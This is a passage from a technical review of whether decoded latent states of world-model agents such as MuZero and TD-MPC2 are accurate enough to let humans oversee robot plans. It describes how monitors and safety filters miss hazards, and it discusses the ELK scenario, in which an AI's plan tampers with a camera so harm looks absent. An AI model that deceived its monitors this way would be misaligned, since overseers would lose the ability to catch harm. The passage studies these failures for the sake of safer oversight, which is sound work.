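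The probes did not always transfer to new rooms, and they failed worst when the agents observed their absolute coordinates and the new room lay elsewhere on the map. Agents that observed only their direction and the distances to nearby walls had more stable latent states. The dynamics network's prediction errors also grew in unfamiliar rooms, mainly when the agents relied on absolute coordinates.

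A failed transfer does not prove that the latent state lost the position. Suppose it records the absolute coordinate $x$ perfectly, and the training room runs from 0 to 13. In that room, position within the room is simply $x/13$, and the probe learns this rule. In a room that starts at 13, the same rule gives an answer that is too high by exactly 1 everywhere. If positions are spread evenly, their variance is $1/12$, so

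$$R^2=1-\frac{1^2}{1/12}=-11,$$

although subtracting a constant would correct every prediction. The probe for direction is a cleaner test, because a given direction looks the same in the agent's observation in every room. Mesbah and Wu also compared the latent states of matching positions in different rooms without using a probe, and found that their geometry could become less similar after a move.

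*Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) plots the paths of TD-MPC2's latent states during 80 tasks and describes them as noisier and less organised than those of the paper's own agent. The plots reduce each latent state to a few dimensions, so a noisy path doesn't show that a probe would fail to recover positions or velocities from the full state.

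Image decoders for such agents are rarer still. In *Valdi*, Lindenberg and Chitta (2026) trained two agents modelled on TD-MPC to play a racing game, one with a deterministic dynamics network and one with a diffusion model, which can generate different futures from the same start. They then froze each agent and fitted a pixel decoder to its encoded states from episodes that agent had played. The decoded futures showed the car on different continuations of the track, which is only partly visible. Running the diffusion model for more steps made the futures more varied but slightly reduced the score.

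Lindenberg and Chitta argue that training each decoder on its own agent's latent states ensures that the images faithfully reflect that agent's predictions. Their argument holds for encoded states, but the predictions are unrolled states, and the decoder was never trained on those. Lindenberg and Chitta do not report how accurate the images are.

Another of their measurements suggests that imagined and real states differ. They subtracted the value of each imagined state from the value of the state the agent actually reached at that step. For the deterministic network, the average difference was −0.62 after one step and −3.65 after five, so the imagined states had higher values than the real ones, and the gap grew over time. Errors in the dynamics network could cause this, but so could the planner, which picks the action sequences with the highest predicted returns and therefore favours overestimates.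 The agent also replanned after each action, so it may not have carried out the sequence it had imagined. Replaying the imagined actions in the game and decoding both sets of states would separate these causes.

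## Whether the model responds correctly to interventions and new policies

Even an accurate decoder doesn't show that the agent's networks use the decoded variable, or that they use it correctly. A stronger test is to change the latent state and compare the predicted result with what the simulator does after the same change. Another is to have the model evaluate actions and policies outside its training data. TD-MPC2 and MuZero have both done poorly on such tests, although some of TD-MPC2's failures may come from the test itself.

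### Information present and information used

Suppose a latent state for the maze stores the wall colour and the distance $x$ to the goal, and the value network computes $0.9^x$. Changing the colour then does not affect any prediction. Changing $x$ from 3 to 2 raises the predicted value from 0.729 to 0.81, which is the true value one cell closer to the goal. A network that computed $0.8^x$ would also use the distance, but it would predict 0.64 instead of 0.81.

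In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied the difference between storing and using information in the language model BERT. They removed a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the internal states and measured how much BERT's word predictions changed. How well a probe could recover a property was not correlated with how important that property was to the predictions. Belinkov also reviews work in which probes found features that a model used, so a probe score alone doesn't show whether a model uses a feature.

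### Changing TD-MPC2's latent state

In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues trained 35 TD-MPC2 models to swing up a pendulum. Five had default settings, and the other 30 had a different training horizon, latent size or amount of noise in the data. A fixed random network turned the pendulum's three state numbers into a 32-number observation.

To compare latent states with observations, the researchers fitted an affine map, $g(z)=Wz+b$. They unrolled each model along recorded actions, mapped the unrolled states to observations and scored the predicted paths:

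$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\sum_w d_F(\hat\tau_w,\tau_w)}{\sum_w m_w}$$

For each stretch of play $w$, $d_F$ is the Fréchet distance between the predicted path $\hat\tau_w$ and the true path $\tau_w$, and $m_w$ is the true path's greatest distance from its starting point. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting no motion scores 0. The Fréchet distance compares the shapes of two paths and allows for differences in timing, so a model can score well by predicting the right path at the wrong speed.

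The researchers compared TD-MPC2 with several simple baselines, including a memoriser that repeatedly looks up the most similar stored observation. The table gives mean scores for the default settings, and its last column shows the number of settings in which TD-MPC2 significantly beat the strongest baseline.

| Steps ahead | TD-MPC2 | Memoriser | Significant advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.465 | 2 of 7 settings |
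| 10 | 0.577 | 0.277 | 6 of 7 settings |
| 25 | −0.013 | −0.607 | 0 of 7 settings |

At 25 steps, TD-MPC2 did not reliably beat the strongest baseline, which predicts that the pendulum never moves. With default settings, TD-MPC2 still beat the memoriser in all five runs. The 25-step result therefore shows that the model's predictions had become very poor, but not that it had merely memorised its data.

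For comparison, the researchers also scored simulators whose gravity was wrong by up to a factor of 2.7 and whose damping and motor strength were wrong by up to a factor of 1.6. At ten steps, these simulators averaged 0.589. TD-MPC2 scored about the same, 0.577, although its errors may be of a different kind.

In the intervention test, the researchers overwrote part of a latent state with values from another pendulum state and unrolled the model from there. They compared the resulting change in the predicted observation, $\Delta\hat y$, with the change in the simulator, $\Delta y$. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the relative error is

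$$\frac{\|\Delta\hat y-\Delta y\|}{\|\Delta y\|}.$$

A model that predicts no effect has an error of 1. Across the seven settings, the mean error was 0.84–1.05 after five steps, 1.29–1.61 after ten and 1.73–2.27 after 25. In every setting, the models' responses at ten and 25 steps were worse than predicting no effect.

An error above 1 doesn't mean that the response had nothing to do with the true one. If the predicted response is $s$ times as large as the true one and points at an angle $\theta$ to it, the error is

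$$\sqrt{1+s^2-2s\cos\theta}.$$

A model that predicts the pendulum's response in the right direction but three times too large has an error of 2, and so does a model that predicts a response of the right size in the opposite direction. Francisco and colleagues report only the combined error, so their results don't distinguish the two cases.

### Whether the model or the test failed

The affine map is one possible source of error. TD-MPC2's latent states pass through a softmax, so they may store the pendulum's motion in a curved form that no affine map can undo. Francisco and colleagues acknowledge this, but don't report how well the map fitted. It can't have been very inaccurate, because it achieved a skill score of 0.577 at ten steps, but measuring a response requires more precision than following a path. A map with an error of 10% of the pendulum's range can show roughly where the pendulum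 goes, but it may hide a response of only 5%.

As in Cheung and He's test of LeWorldModel, applying the map to the encoding of the simulator's true outcome would show how much of the error comes from the map.

The choice of states may also matter. The researchers fitted the map and ran the interventions on states far from anything in the training data, in which the pendulum spun faster than random actions normally make it spin. Wrong responses there show that the model fails to generalise, but not that it responds wrongly in the states the agent normally meets. Because the researchers fitted the map on unusual states, it also had to extrapolate to ordinary ones in the skill test.

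The third possible cause is which part of the latent state the researchers changed. They changed it only along the directions in which the encoder's output varies most as the observation changes, and left the rest as it was. The result mixes two states, and the encoder may never produce such a mixture. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from $(1,0)$ and the second from $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which lies outside the circle.

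TD-MPC2's softmax, which keeps each group of numbers positive with a sum of one, makes this easy to see. Suppose a group has only three entries, and the original and replacement states are

$$(0.05,\ 0.05,\ 0.9)\quad\text{and}\quad(0.9,\ 0,\ 0.1).$$

If the intervention copies only the difference between the first two entries, it produces $(0.5,-0.4,0.9)$. The entries still sum to one, but the encoder can't output a negative number. The dynamics network never received such a state in training, so its response is weak evidence of how it predicts a real pendulum.

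Unnatural states can also make an intervention look successful when it isn't. Grant and colleagues show that such states can activate pathways the network doesn't normally use and still produce the expected output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this kind of illusion for interventions on chosen directions. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that real networks provide no ground truth about which interventions succeed for the right reason.

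### Interventions on other networks

The evidence looks more favourable for a model that learns to predict observations. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang probed the Atari models IRIS and DIAMOND but reports interventions only on one layer of IRIS in Breakout. IRIS divides each frame into 16 tokens and predicts them in sequence. Zhang shifted its hidden states along a probe's direction and measured the change in the predicted token probabilities as a KL divergence. The size of the shift and the KL divergence had a correlation of about 0.97 for the ball's two coordinates and the paddle's position.

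This shows that the predictions depend on those directions, but the high correlation is weak evidence that the directions are special. For small shifts, the KL divergence grows roughly as $\alpha^2$ in any direction that affects the output. If the shifts are evenly spaced from zero, $|\alpha|$ and $\alpha^2$ already have a correlation of 0.97. Zhang reports no shifts in random directions for comparison.

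The test also measures how much the prediction changed, not whether the ball moved to the right place. When Francisco and colleagues intervened, TD-MPC2's predictions also changed, but in the wrong way or by the wrong amount. The two studies therefore don't show that training a model to predict observations makes its responses more accurate.

A more demanding test succeeded on an agent that learned from reward and has no separate world model. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Their probes recovered where the agent would later walk and which way it would push each box. The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and added probe directions to the agent's internal state to make it take the long route.

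This worked in 56–99% of cases, depending on the layer and the type of level. Random directions of similar size worked in 4–34%, so the control is needed. Learning from reward can evidently produce internal variables that an agent uses in the way a probe suggests. But the Sokoban agent has no dynamics network like the ones MuZero and TD-MPC2 unroll, so the result doesn't show whether their unrolled states respond correctly.

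### Changing the actions

Researchers can avoid artificial latent states by changing the agent's actions instead. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, ran the same actions in a simulator and in a model, and used linear probes to compare the physical results. The models included five published TD-MPC2 models of different sizes, tested on a task where a simulated cheetah has to run.

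The models that predicted the physical results less accurately also earned lower returns (the rank correlation was −0.90), although all five predicted rewards well. The largest model, with 317 million parameters, was among the best at predicting rewards but the worst at predicting the physical results, and its return collapsed. Hansen and colleagues had found that this size performed best on average across 80 tasks. Five related models on one task can't establish a general rule, but they show that accurate reward predictions don't guarantee accurate responses to actions.

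Vakalis also designed a stricter test with two preliminary checks. The probe must recover the variable from real encoded states, and it must detect the effect of the actions when given the encoding of the real outcome. The test evaluates the model's own prediction only if both checks pass. Three newly trained TD-MPC2 models failed the preliminary checks, so the test could not evaluate their dynamics. The pendulum interventions had no such checks, so their large errors are harder to attribute to the model.

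Three LeWorldModel agents passed both checks on the cheetah's speed, but their predicted effects after five steps had an $R^2$ between −6.3 and −3.4, far worse than predicting no effect. The latent state as a whole changed in nearly the right direction, but the part of the change that represented speed was almost unrelated to the true effect and about twice its size. The probe measured the real effects poorly, explaining only 13–20% of their variation. Still, LeWorldModel learns without rewards, so this kind of failure isn't specific to agents that learn from values.

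### A perfect decoder and a wrong plan

A model can also respond correctly to every action in its data and wrongly to others. In the corridor with its goal at the right-hand end, suppose the latent state is the distance to the goal. A decoder can draw the agent's position perfectly from this state. The agent now always moves right, so the distance falls by one at every step in its recent data. The dynamics network can fit this data with the rule $z\mapsto z-1$ and ignore the action.

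Three cells from the goal, the planner considers moving left twice. The agent would really end up five cells away, where the value is $0.9^5=0.590$. The model predicts that it will be one cell away, where the value is 0.9. Neither move earns a reward, so the true and predicted values of the plan are

$$0.9^2\times0.590=0.478\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.9^2\times0.9=0.729.$$

The model assigns the same value to two moves left as to two moves right. A decoder would produce a sharp image of the wrong cell. Testing the decoder on the agent's recent episodes would not reveal the mistake, because those episodes contain no moves to the left.

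### How MuZero evaluates unfamiliar policies

He and colleagues tested whether MuZero makes such errors in *What model does MuZero learn?* They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout, all in deterministic versions. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they measured the error in the predicted total reward:

$$\left|\sum_{k=1}^{h}\gamma^{k-1}\left(r_{t+k}-\hat r^{k}\right)\right|$$

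This leaves out the value network, so it tests only the encoder, the dynamics network and the predicted rewards. In Cart Pole, where each step earns a reward of 1 until the pole falls, an error means the model mispredicts whether or when the pole will fall.

The errors for the agent's own policy were close to zero over the first few steps but grew steadily with the horizon, even within the five or ten steps that the agents unrolled in training. So the models were not strictly value equivalent, even for the policy that had produced their data.

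The researchers next evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and every sequence of four in the other two environments. In all three, the less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error. The pattern seemed to become clearer with training, possibly because a more settled policy tries fewer alternatives.

They also used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on the agent's later policies. This limits planning, because a search can't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

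MuZero's search reduces the damage through its bonus for actions that the policy network favours. The score of an action $a$ is roughly

$$Q(a)+1.25\,p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt N}{1+n(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average return so far, $p(a)$ is the policy network's probability, $n(a)$ is the number of visits to the action and $N$ is the total number of visits. Suppose a familiar action is worth 0.6 and the model estimates it correctly, while an unfamiliar one is worth 0.2 but the model estimates 0.8. If these estimates stay fixed and both actions have equal probability, about 37 of the first 50 visits go to the bad action. If the policy network gives the familiar action a probability of 0.95, only about 14 do.

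The protection weakens as the search grows. After 800 visits in the same example, about 630 have gone to the bad action despite its low probability. This may partly explain why very large searches lowered the scores of Guei and colleagues' agents in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man.

He and colleagues confirmed the effect in Cart Pole, where the search followed sequences with smaller value errors when it used the policy network's probabilities. With this guidance, agents using search played better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. When the policy network didn't guide the search, planning with the learned model worked somewhat in Cart Pole, though much worse than with the real simulator, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

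These planning tests are harder on the model than normal play, because He and colleagues replaced the value network with random rollouts in the model. The model is least accurate on random actions, and in Lunar Lander the planning horizon was 128 steps, far beyond the ten used in training. The simulator did much better with the same rollouts, so errors in the model do explain the gap. But in the same study, ordinary MuZero, with its value network, played substantially better with search than without it in all three environments. The researchers speculate that the model mainly helps MuZero compute values and policies, rather than discover new plans.

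### TD-MPC2's value network

TD-MPC2 has a similar mismatch. Its planner chooses the actions during training, but its value network estimates the return of the policy network acting alone. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared these estimates with the policy network's average return over 100 episodes. The value network overestimated the return by 15% in Hopper-Stand, where an action has four numbers, and by 231% in Dog-Trot, where it has 36. On two humanoid tasks with 61 numbers per action, the errors were 746% and 2,159%.

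Lin and colleagues argue that these errors persist because the planner avoids many of the poor actions that the policy network would take. The agent then never observes the results of those actions, so the value network has no data to correct its estimates.

*Dream-MPC* only partly confirms this. On Dog Run, TD-MPC2 overestimated values early in training but underestimated them at the end. When its value network was used to evaluate episodes from a stronger agent, it was fairly accurate for those with low returns but underestimated the better ones. A version trained without the planner gave nearly the same value to every episode, presumably because its training data included no episodes that good. A decoder could recover the dog's position and speed perfectly in all these episodes without revealing the error, because the error is in the value network.

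## What decoded states could tell a human overseer

MuZero and TD-MPC2 cannot explain their actions in words, because their networks output only latent states, rewards, values and actions. But both agents predict the results of an action before taking it. If a decoder turned those predictions into pictures, a person could inspect a robot's plan and stop the robot before it did damage. Guei and colleagues describe MuZero's planning as opaque and present their analysis as a step towards more transparent AI systems.

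The argument for this kind of oversight has five premises:

1. The agent chooses actions by comparing unrolled states, so the unrolled states of the chosen plan represent what it expects to happen.
2. Those states contain the facts that matter to the overseer, such as whether someone is standing in the way.
3. The decoder recovers these facts from the states and doesn't fill them in from its own training data.
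4. The predictions are accurate enough to reveal harm in advance.
5. The overseer can recognise the harm in the picture in time to prevent it.

An overseer who sees a collision in a decoded image has good reason to stop and check, even if the decoder is unreliable, but an image of a safe outcome justifies going ahead only if all five premises hold.

### Choosing a future to render

TD-MPC2 unrolls about 3,000 action sequences before every action. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* explains that the planner moves its plan towards a weighted average of the best sequences. Pictures decoded from individual candidates can therefore mislead an overseer. If half of the best sequences pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average heads straight for it, although none of the candidates does. The overseer can avoid this problem by unrolling the model once more along the actions the robot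 is about to carry out and decoding those states.

That picture still covers only the planner's three steps, not the later steps that the value estimate accounts for. Unrolling the model further would show more, but TD-MPC2's predictions for a pendulum were already very poor after 25 steps.

Decoding the most visited branch of MuZero's search tree, though a natural choice, may not explain the agent's action. Agents trained with search played Ms. Pac-Man almost as well without it, so the policy network probably determined most of their moves.

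### Convincing but wrong predictions

A wrong prediction can look as realistic as a correct one. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a large video model on 200 control tasks and found three kinds of error. The model could redraw an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data, predict a future that ignored the action, or show impossible events, such as a Pong ball jumping back into play after a point. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a model that, outside its training data, predicted that a robot would jump from a failure straight to a safe state, an error that would be especially dangerous for an overseer.

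Some harm is also impossible to foresee from the observations. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot tilt an opaque bottle full of rice. A model that received only camera images predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, this happened only once in 50 trials.

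### What people gain from the pictures

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested decoded images on 70 people without AI expertise. Participants watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simple video game and had to work out why. Thirty-seven of them also saw images of what the world would have had to look like for the agent to act correctly. This group understood the agent significantly better than the others and also trusted it more. That trust is only useful if the images are accurate. The agent was a DreamerV3 that learned to reconstruct its observations, and the researchers had deliberately overfitted it to fixed surroundings.

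People can't inspect a new plan several times a second, so a practical monitor would have to be automatic. In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) connected a frozen DreamerV3 model to a vision-language model. A small added layer converts predicted latent states into inputs for the language model, which describes each plan's outcome in words and picks the most suitable plan. This raised a robot's success by more than 30%. They report that the language model extracted fine details from the latent states that it missed in reconstructed images, so images may not be the best format for an automatic overseer.

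### The robot and the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room, because its reward depends only on the box. An overseer faces a further problem if the robot plans with a model trained on that reward, since the model may not represent the vase at all.

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 when the box arrives, and the discount is 0.9. The direct route takes five moves and breaks the vase, while a detour takes seven and leaves it standing. The two plans are worth

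$$0.9^4=0.656\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.9^6=0.531,$$

so the robot takes the direct route. The vase is too light to slow the box down, so its condition never affects a reward, a value or the best action. Value equivalence therefore allows the agent to give a room with an intact vase and a room with a broken one the same latent state. If it does, both plans end in the same latent state, with the box at its destination.

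Researchers now fit a post-hoc decoder to recordings of people operating the robot. The operators usually steered around the vase, so it is intact in 95% of the frames that show the box at its destination. Let a pixel of the vase be 1 when the vase is standing and 0 when it is gone. A decoder trained with squared error outputs the average, as it did with the purple walls in the maze, so it outputs 0.95 for this pixel after both plans.

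The overseer sees an almost perfect vase at the end of a plan that breaks it. The agent's latent state contains nothing about the vase, so the agent hasn't predicted that it stays intact. If the researchers had trained the decoder on the robot's own recordings, with the vase broken in 90% of frames, the same latent state would decode to 0.1. The vase would then seem to be missing even after the detour.

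Measuring the error on the vase alone would reveal the problem, because the decoder shows the vase no more accurately than the average image does in frames where the box is at its destination.

Even if the encoder records the vase, plain MuZero's dynamics network may produce a latent state in which the vase is still intact after the robot has hit it, just as it may produce one in which the maze's walls have changed colour. Even a perfect decoder would then show the wrong outcome.

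The risk is greatest for harm that doesn't interfere with the task. A vase heavy enough to stop the box would change the value of the direct route, so an accurate agent would have to represent it.

### A block missing from a planner's latent states

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) reports a similar gap in a trained model. A planner steers a ball through a maze with a block at a random position. The model receives camera images and the ball's position and speed, but only the images show the block. A filter checks each planned action and brakes the ball if a collision seems likely.

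The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter that read the planner's latent states made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. In 116 pairs, it accepted the action in both scenes, even though the action caused a collision in one of them. The researchers had set the filter to accept about 2% of all dangerous actions, but it accepted 15% of those that were dangerous because of the block.

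Mootz and colleagues point out that a filter that reads only the latent state cannot distinguish between two scenes that have the same latent state. A decoder has the same limitation.

The result shows that a planner's latent state can leave out an object that is visible in its images and blocks its ball. It doesn't show that training on reward causes such gaps, because the model learned without any reward, by predicting its next latent state and the actions between states.

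### Reconstruction and consistency losses

An obvious remedy is to add a loss that requires the latent state to retain more information. A consistency loss is unlikely to be enough, because Mootz and colleagues' model already had a similar loss and still left the block out of its latent state.

A reconstruction loss penalises leaving the vase out of the latent state, but only slightly if the vase is small. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* fitted linear probes to four models trained on robot tasks with irrelevant moving objects. Averaged over six tasks, the $R^2$ for the positions of these objects was 0.00 in both models without a reconstruction loss, 0.19 in a version of Dreamer and 0.73 in a model that plans with compressed images. Dreamer's score ranged from 0.00 to 0.81 depending on the task, so a reconstruction loss doesn't guarantee that the latent state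 will include a particular object.

A decoder requires extra computation, which *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025) gives as a reason why TD-MPC2 has none. The model with compressed images also acted slightly worse than a policy trained without a world model, and the researchers suspect it used capacity on pixels.

Reconstructing camera images can't help with harm that the camera doesn't capture. In another of Kim and colleagues' experiments, a robot had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before it overheated. With a model trained only on colour images, the robot failed in 17 of 20 trials. The researchers then trained the model to reconstruct infrared images too, still giving it only colour images as input. The robot then lifted the pan every time, but often earlier than necessary, because its input still didn't show how hot the wax was.

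### More rewards or named hazards

Training an agent on many rewards can force it to represent more of its environment, including variables that no reward directly depends on. Letcher and colleagues found this with velocity in Reacher, where velocity affects later rewards. The vase affects no rewards, so training would force the agent to represent it only if at least one reward were made to depend on it, and a designer who thought of that could simply penalise breaking the vase. With random rewards based on everything in the camera image, the designer wouldn't have to name the vase, but the agent would have to learn many values unrelated to its job.

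Researchers can also probe for specific hazards. A probe can't recover a vase that the latent state has lost, but if the probe scored near zero, the overseer would at least know not to rely on the pictures. Mootz and colleagues trained a separate encoder on safety labels and had it read the camera images directly. The filter using this encoder made the right decision for both scenes in 86% of the pairs. With it, the planner reached 72% of its goals, compared with 39% when the filter read the planner's own latent states. Adding the safety labels to the planner's own training helped much less, and the filter separated only 10% of the pairs.

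The separate encoder classifies whether an action is dangerous but does not show what the agent expects to happen, so it is a substitute for inspecting the plan. It also needs labelled examples of each hazard. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that there may be too many possible side effects, such as a broken vase, to identify and penalise them all.

### Reporting uncertainty

A decoder could output a probability for each detail in its picture. In the vase example, a well-calibrated decoder would give the vase a 95% chance of being intact after either plan. That matches the frequency in its training data, but it doesn't show whether the plan the robot is about to carry out would leave the vase intact.

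Hansen and Wang decode a predicted latent state, encode the resulting image again and measure how far the result is from the original:

$$u=\|z-h(D(z))\|.$$

This score and two others tracked the model's real prediction errors across 9,000 test sequences. But if the encoder ignores the vase, pictures with an intact or broken vase re-encode to the same state, so $u$ can be zero even when the picture shows the vase in the wrong condition. Another of the paper's scores measures how much repeated random predictions differ. It is always zero for MuZero and TD-MPC2 because their networks are deterministic. TD-MPC2 trains five value networks, but their disagreement concerns the reward, which doesn't depend on the vase.

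*MEND* (2026) locates errors in particular regions of a predicted latent state and uses a decoder only for inspection. This method might suit MuZero's feature maps better than TD-MPC2's single vector, but it has the same limit, because it can't flag a region for leaving out something the encoder never records.

Acting on uncertainty also makes a robot more cautious. Kim and colleagues adjusted their pouring robot's threshold so that the robot would rarely spill. The robot completed 18% of harmless pours from an empty bottle with only a camera, compared with 60% when it also had the touch sensor.

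### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a related problem. An AI guards a diamond by predicting what a security camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose video looks best. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can produce a video in which the diamond looks safe. To predict that video correctly, the AI must somehow represent the swap or the tampering. The problem is to train a second network, called a reporter, to report it.

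People can train the reporter only on cases they understand. Christiano and colleagues contrast two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator reads the answer from the model's internal state, while a human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers in training, but only the direct translator reports tampering that people can't see.

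A decoder that fills in the vase resembles the human simulator, because it infers the vase from the position of the box and what usually happens. But Christiano and colleagues assume that the model contains the missing fact, since it couldn't predict the video otherwise. An agent trained on reward can make all its predictions correctly without representing the vase, and then no reporter could reveal what happened to it. An overseer therefore has to check whether the latent state contains a fact before trying to elicit it.

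Even a perfect pixel decoder could leave a human overseer unaware of a fact that the latent state contains. The decoder learns to show what the camera will show, so it would miss a vase that breaks out of view.

A sharper decoder could be more misleading. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that uses the model's internal state as a random seed to choose one of the worlds consistent with the observations. A decoder that generates sharp images could similarly draw an intact vase for 95% of latent states and a broken one for the rest, based on irrelevant details. The picture would change with the latent state but contain no information about the vase, and the overseer would not have blur as a warning.

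### No tests on value-trained agents

Recent monitors for planning robots mostly read latent states directly and use pictures as illustrations. *DREAMSTEER* (2026), which steers robots with predicted latent states, decodes them only to help people interpret its predictions. The monitors with the clearest results use models that learned from images or from predicting their own latent states:

| Study | How the model learned its latent states | What checks the plan |
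|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Reconstructing images | A vision-language model |
| Kim and colleagues, wax task | Reconstructing images | A learned safety value |
| Hansen and Wang | Reconstructing images | Uncertainty scores |
| Mootz and colleagues | Predicting latent states and actions | A classifier for dangerous actions |

No published study appears to have used decoded states to monitor a MuZero or TD-MPC agent. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) cites TD-MPC2 as evidence that one method can learn many control tasks, and notes that high returns don't establish physical safety over long periods.

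Mootz and colleagues' scene pairs suggest a direct test of whether an error in a decoded image comes from the decoder or the latent state. Researchers could train TD-MPC2 from images to push a box, with no penalty for breaking a vase, and then freeze its weights. They would run the same actions in two simulated scenes, one with the vase in the robot's path and one with it just to the side, and decode the predicted outcomes. If both decoded images showed an intact vase, they could fit a new decoder to encoded states from recordings in which the vase is broken half the time. If the first decoder had filled in the vase, it should fade to about half its brightness in the new decoder's image. If the latent state wrongly records the vase as standing, it should stay sharp.
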